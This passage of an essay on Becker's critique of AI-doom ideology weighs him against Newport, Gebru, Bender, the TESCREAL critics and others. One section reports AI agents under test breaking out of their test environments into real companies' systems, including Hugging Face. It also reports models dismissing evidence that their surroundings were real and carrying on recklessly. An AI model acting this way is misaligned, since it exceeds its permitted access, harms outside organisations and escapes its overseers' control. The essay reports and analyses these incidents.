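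The sales pitch theory doesn't fit the individuals well. Coxon gave up his job, and Duncan quotes him as saying, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hubinger gave similar warnings in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of AI labs had already signed a letter in July about the pace of development. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, observes that a sense of doom attracts talented people to the company and gives them a purpose, though it sometimes drives them away.

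Becker thinks the billionaires are true believers, so his argument does not depend on the warnings being insincere. A sincere belief can still be good for business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is harder to judge. He published an essay proposing that AI labs slow down their most advanced research, and admitted that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that he should have gone further. An industry-wide slowdown would reduce Anthropic's growth somewhat but leave the company near the front, so Amodei could believe in the danger and also favor a slowdown for business reasons.

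Newport had been more inclined to see talk of extinction as marketing. Earlier in the year he had suggested that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize for marketing, according to the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). By September, conversations with people connected to the AI companies had convinced him that belief in a coming superintelligence drives much of the companies' irresponsible behavior. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he borrowed Becker's phrase "technological salvation" for this belief. He supported a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next.

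On his podcast, Becker treated the warnings as old claims that had returned to the news. He and Newport agree that language models won't become superintelligent, but Newport's argument is a useful correction to Becker's. If belief in superintelligence makes companies reckless, it causes present harm as well as hiding it. In that case, reporters who ask what Anthropic's staff believe about extinction are investigating the source of that harm, and it would be strange to call their questions a distraction.

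In November, people worried about extinction turned against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organized a statement, published on November 18, that called the company "not a safe AI company." The organizers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and pointed out that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By November 24, the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

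In 2023 the same organization published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, and both Altman and Amodei signed it. Becker's premise fits 2023 better than 2026, because a company preparing to sell shares gains nothing from a public letter in which prominent scientists call it unsafe.

However, not all the signers expected doom. The psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and a few days later he insisted on distinguishing AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). His signature supports Becker in one respect, since it shows that a person can oppose Anthropic's behavior without believing that its machines will kill everyone.

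### When AI agents broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems. These events make it harder to sort the dangers of AI into speculative risks and present harms.

Newport explains that such an agent relies on an ordinary computer program, which sends a language model a description of the goal and the current situation and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out the answer, records what happened and prompts the model again. Millions of programmers use agents like this with little trouble. Newport compares running the dangerous ones to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square, because they had hacking tools, a model without its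 usual restrictions, few limits on their actions, and permission to keep trying for days without supervision.

On this account, the break-ins resulted from negligence. Newport thinks OpenAI was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it considered a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not extinction. He says the companies could stop running these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Becker could accept all of this without changing his mind, because it describes a powerful company whose carelessness harmed real people, and superintelligence isn't needed to explain what happened.

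But the incidents also resemble what safety researchers have long warned about, a system pursuing its goal past the limits its makers intended. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes models that had been told they were in a simulation, although a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the cases it assessed.

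A break-in at one company is far less serious than human extinction, and these cases don't show that AI will ever cause it. But they do show that the same failure can be both a present harm and a reason to worry about more capable systems. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He doesn't need to decide which kind of danger he is investigating before he asks OpenAI why it ran the test, who was supervising it and what would have stopped the agents.

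## How Becker's position compares with those of Gebru, Bender and the TESCREAL critics

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had been criticizing language models for years before Becker's book came out. Gebru is a computer scientist who helped lead Google's ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Bender share many of Becker's conclusions but started from different evidence. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Becker is more likely to use comparisons between planets, as when he said in TWiT's *Mars, AI, and Tech Billionaires* that six hours after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit, Earth was still nicer for a mammal than Mars has ever been.

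### The stochastic parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Google fired Gebru over the paper in 2020, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), although the company said she had resigned.

The paper's first criticism was about carbon emissions. It cited an estimate that one automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for the average person. That estimate was much too high. Google engineers led by David Patterson later calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tons. But the concern about emissions remains because companies have since built so many data centers.

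The second complaint was about training data. Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of the internet, so a model learns their views and prejudices, and collecting more of the same text doesn't help. Gebru still holds this view. In August 2026 she told Democracy Now! that the internet "represents hegemonic views."

Bender and colleagues also argued that language models understand nothing. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and the models had learned only from the forms. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to words coming from a person. Bender and colleagues therefore called a language model a "stochastic parrot," which strings words together according to probability. As an example of what can happen when people trust fluent text, they cited a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation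 software turned his "good morning" into "attack them."

Becker's example of the Eiffel Tower being visible from Spain makes much the same point. But Bender's argument doesn't involve simulating a brain, so it would still hold if Becker turned out to be wrong about molecules. Its weakness is that it describes the training methods of 2021. Developers now also train models on pictures, people's ratings of the models' answers and the results of running code, all of which connect words to something besides other words. People can still argue about whether this amounts to understanding, but the paper's warnings about bias and cost don't depend on the answer.

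### "AI" as a marketing term

In *The AI Con*, published a few weeks after Becker's book, Bender and Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. Becker agrees. TWiT's AI-written, human-edited summary of his interview quotes him as saying "AI is a marketing tool." The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* applies the idea to chatbots, calling them "brilliant marketing" that companies use as proof that bigger advances are close.

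They have a point about the name "artificial intelligence", which researchers coined in 1955 for a grant proposal. But a misleading name isn't evidence of how well a product works. Becker's preferred description, a text and image generator, is technically accurate for most current systems, but nobody would guess from it that one of them could break into Hugging Face.

### Who gains from talk of doom

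Bender and Hanna also anticipated the argument of Becker's *Atlantic* review. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes their line "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." They accept that some signers of extinction warnings are sincere, but say others are running a con. They accuse Elon Musk and Sam Altman of using the supposed danger to attract investment, and Malo Bourgon of using it to fund his research center. Bourgon is a poor example, because he runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

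Becker also used the word "grifters" in the review, which is hard to reconcile with his telling Hendrix that the billionaires are true believers. But his argument holds even if everyone is sincere, so it is stronger than Bender and Hanna's version, which depends on guesses about people's motives.

Gebru's current view is closer to Bender and Hanna's. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist." She thinks the warnings imply that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger because they wanted defense contracts and were about to sell shares to the public, but added that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. If her theory fits both selling shares and not selling them, it's hard to see what evidence could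 count against it.

Bender and Hanna have extended the argument to party politics. In the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), they say voters rejected data centers in the November elections and that top Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters." Becker, who told Hendrix that the Democratic Party was too comfortable with billionaires, would probably agree with most of this.

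### What TESCREAL stands for

Gebru wrote the other important text in this tradition, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They needed a short name for a group of ideologies that kept appearing together. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects a singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Listing all this after every name made the paper unreadable, so Gebru and Torres invented the acronym TESCREAL.

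| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | The first organized transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | A machine will improve itself until it far exceeds people |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better |
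| Effective altruism | People should find and fund the ways of doing the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a leading moral priority |

The paper's thesis is that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to change the population by influencing who had children, and some imagined replacing humanity with something better. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterward. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter individuals directly. Torres calls this the second wave of eugenics, and modern transhumanism developed alongside it.

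The last link is Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist and cosmist who edited the first book on AGI in 2007. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a loose connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one. In her reading, Goertzel wants AGI in order to create beings that come after humans.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the old eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of on a machine that is supposed to know everything.

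The history is the strongest part of the argument. The claim that the ideology leads to harmful systems is weaker, partly because Gebru had already given a simpler explanation in 2021. A model trained on prejudiced text will repeat the prejudice, whatever ideology its developers hold.

Becker discusses many of the same ideas as the TESCREAL critics but calls them the "ideology of technological salvation." In his interview with Hendrix, he talked about eugenics, the singularity and AGI without using the term TESCREAL or mentioning Gebru, Torres or Bender. He credited one critic, the historian Jill Lepore, for noticing that Musk misunderstands *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

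### The eugenic history of "general intelligence"

Becker told Hendrix that the concept of general intelligence "has a long and racist history," and that he doesn't think general intelligence exists. He is right about the history. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, believed that talent ran in families and that talented people should have more children. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor lay behind people's performance on different mental tests. American eugenicists ranked people by intelligence and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, studied poor families on the assumption that low intelligence was a key cause of crime and poverty. American states later sterilized tens of thousands of people, many of whom officials had labeled feebleminded.

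This is a good reason to be suspicious when a rich man says that intelligence explains who deserves power. It has much less bearing on machines, because the "general" in AGI usually means that a system can do many kinds of work, which doesn't require Spearman's factor to exist. Useful ideas can also come from terrible people. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists who built much of modern statistics, and researchers now use their methods to show that algorithms are biased.

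### The ideology as a religion

Becker puts more weight on religion than on eugenics. He told Hendrix that the billionaires have "almost a religious faith" in a future where AI takes everyone to an interstellar paradise. This faith gives them moral absolution, a sense of meaning and a promise that they can escape every limit, including death. He traced it partly to Christian millenarianism, the expectation that a great upheaval will soon bring a perfect world, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction." He saw the same refusal to accept limits in people who already worry about the heat death of the universe, trillions upon trillions of years from now, when no usable energy will be left.

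This fits Ray Kurzweil very well, since he hopes a machine can bring back something of his father. It fits Yudkowsky less well. Torres noted at the Truthdig event that Yudkowsky had become more anxious about the singularity since the early 2000s, and he now expects superintelligence to kill everyone. People don't usually adopt a comforting faith and then make it more frightening. Russell Johnson points out in his Religion News Service essay that some believers find predictions of the end reassuring, because the end shows God's power and they are on God's side, but Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone will be on the machine's side.

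### Objections to the acronym

The most common objection to "TESCREAL" is that it groups together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. Brennan concedes that the label is useful to outsiders, because both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider would notice these similarities just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan says Torres treats these assumptions as a single creed, even though an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to be enhanced or to live in space.

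Torres has replied that they never called everyone who identifies with one of the seven ideologies a TESCREAList, and that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count. At the Truthdig event they also argued that doomers and accelerationists want the same future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. This reply is good on ideas but weaker on policy, because it matters whether someone wants to stop AI development or speed it up. As Brennan notes, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen.

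The objection applies to Becker's interviews more than to his book. In his interview with Hendrix, he moved quickly between Musk, Altman and the monarchist blogger Curtis Yarvin, calling them all "they." In the book he describes the ideology as "sprawling and ill defined," a phrase Farrell quotes, and argues separately against Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the longtermists.

Another objection is that a claim can be true even if it has roots in eugenics. Gebru and Torres would reply that the influence of eugenics continues. Torres told the Truthdig audience that discriminatory attitudes turned up everywhere once they looked, and that leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and intelligence. If so, this is a reason not to let these people decide what AI should be for, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what AI can do. The objection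 is weaker against Becker because he argues at length that their plans won't work, and his practical arguments, such as the lack of air on Mars, don't depend on any link to eugenics.

Brennan also dislikes Torres calling the bundle a "secular religion," because atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least 1933, when the first Humanist Manifesto appeared. This argument works against a critic who objects only that a movement gives people a purpose. Becker argues more specifically that the wish to escape death makes people accept bad evidence. Even if he is right about Kurzweil's motives, he still has to refute Kurzweil's forecast.

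Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change, he says, depends on whether they believe AI may kill everyone within 30 years, not on their view of longtermism. Becker's book answers this point better than the TESCREAL paper does, because he at least tries to show that such an AI isn't coming.

### Two other kinds of skepticism

Henry Farrell shares Becker's doubts about AGI, and called *More Everything Forever* a "great book" when he republished his review as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026). The title refers to the alchemists whom the emperor Rudolf II paid to look for the Philosopher's Stone. But Farrell is kinder to the believers than Becker is. He recalls Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to accumulate the capital that modern industry needed. Hope of eternal life may likewise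 have led people to fund language models that sensible investors would have rejected.

Farrell also observes that the book is about the idea of AI and covers little of AI as a working technology, which is the subject of his own research. He and several colleagues treat language models as a social technology, a new way of organizing what people already know, comparable to markets, bureaucracies and print. On this view, a model can change how governments and companies work without having a mind, so Becker's question about whether it really understands Paris becomes less urgent.

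Becker gives only about a page to the ideology's influence on Washington think tanks, and Farrell makes this part of his case stronger. Farrell says that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like the singularity soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. His evidence is off-the-record conversations, which readers can't check, but if he is right, the ideas Becker criticizes have already shaped American foreign policy.

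Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are further from Becker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

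Becker told the TWiT hosts that AI should be seen as "normal technology," a phrase Narayanan and Kapoor had used in the title of a 2025 essay. He meant that AI will be good at some things and bad at others, like any other tool. But Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so for them a normal technology can still transform the economy over several decades.

This difference affects the policies they recommend. Becker wants to cap personal wealth at around $500 million. Kapoor and his coauthors want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI's dangers. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. A government that followed only Becker's advice might have fewer billionaires, but it would have little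 reason to prepare for automated AI research.
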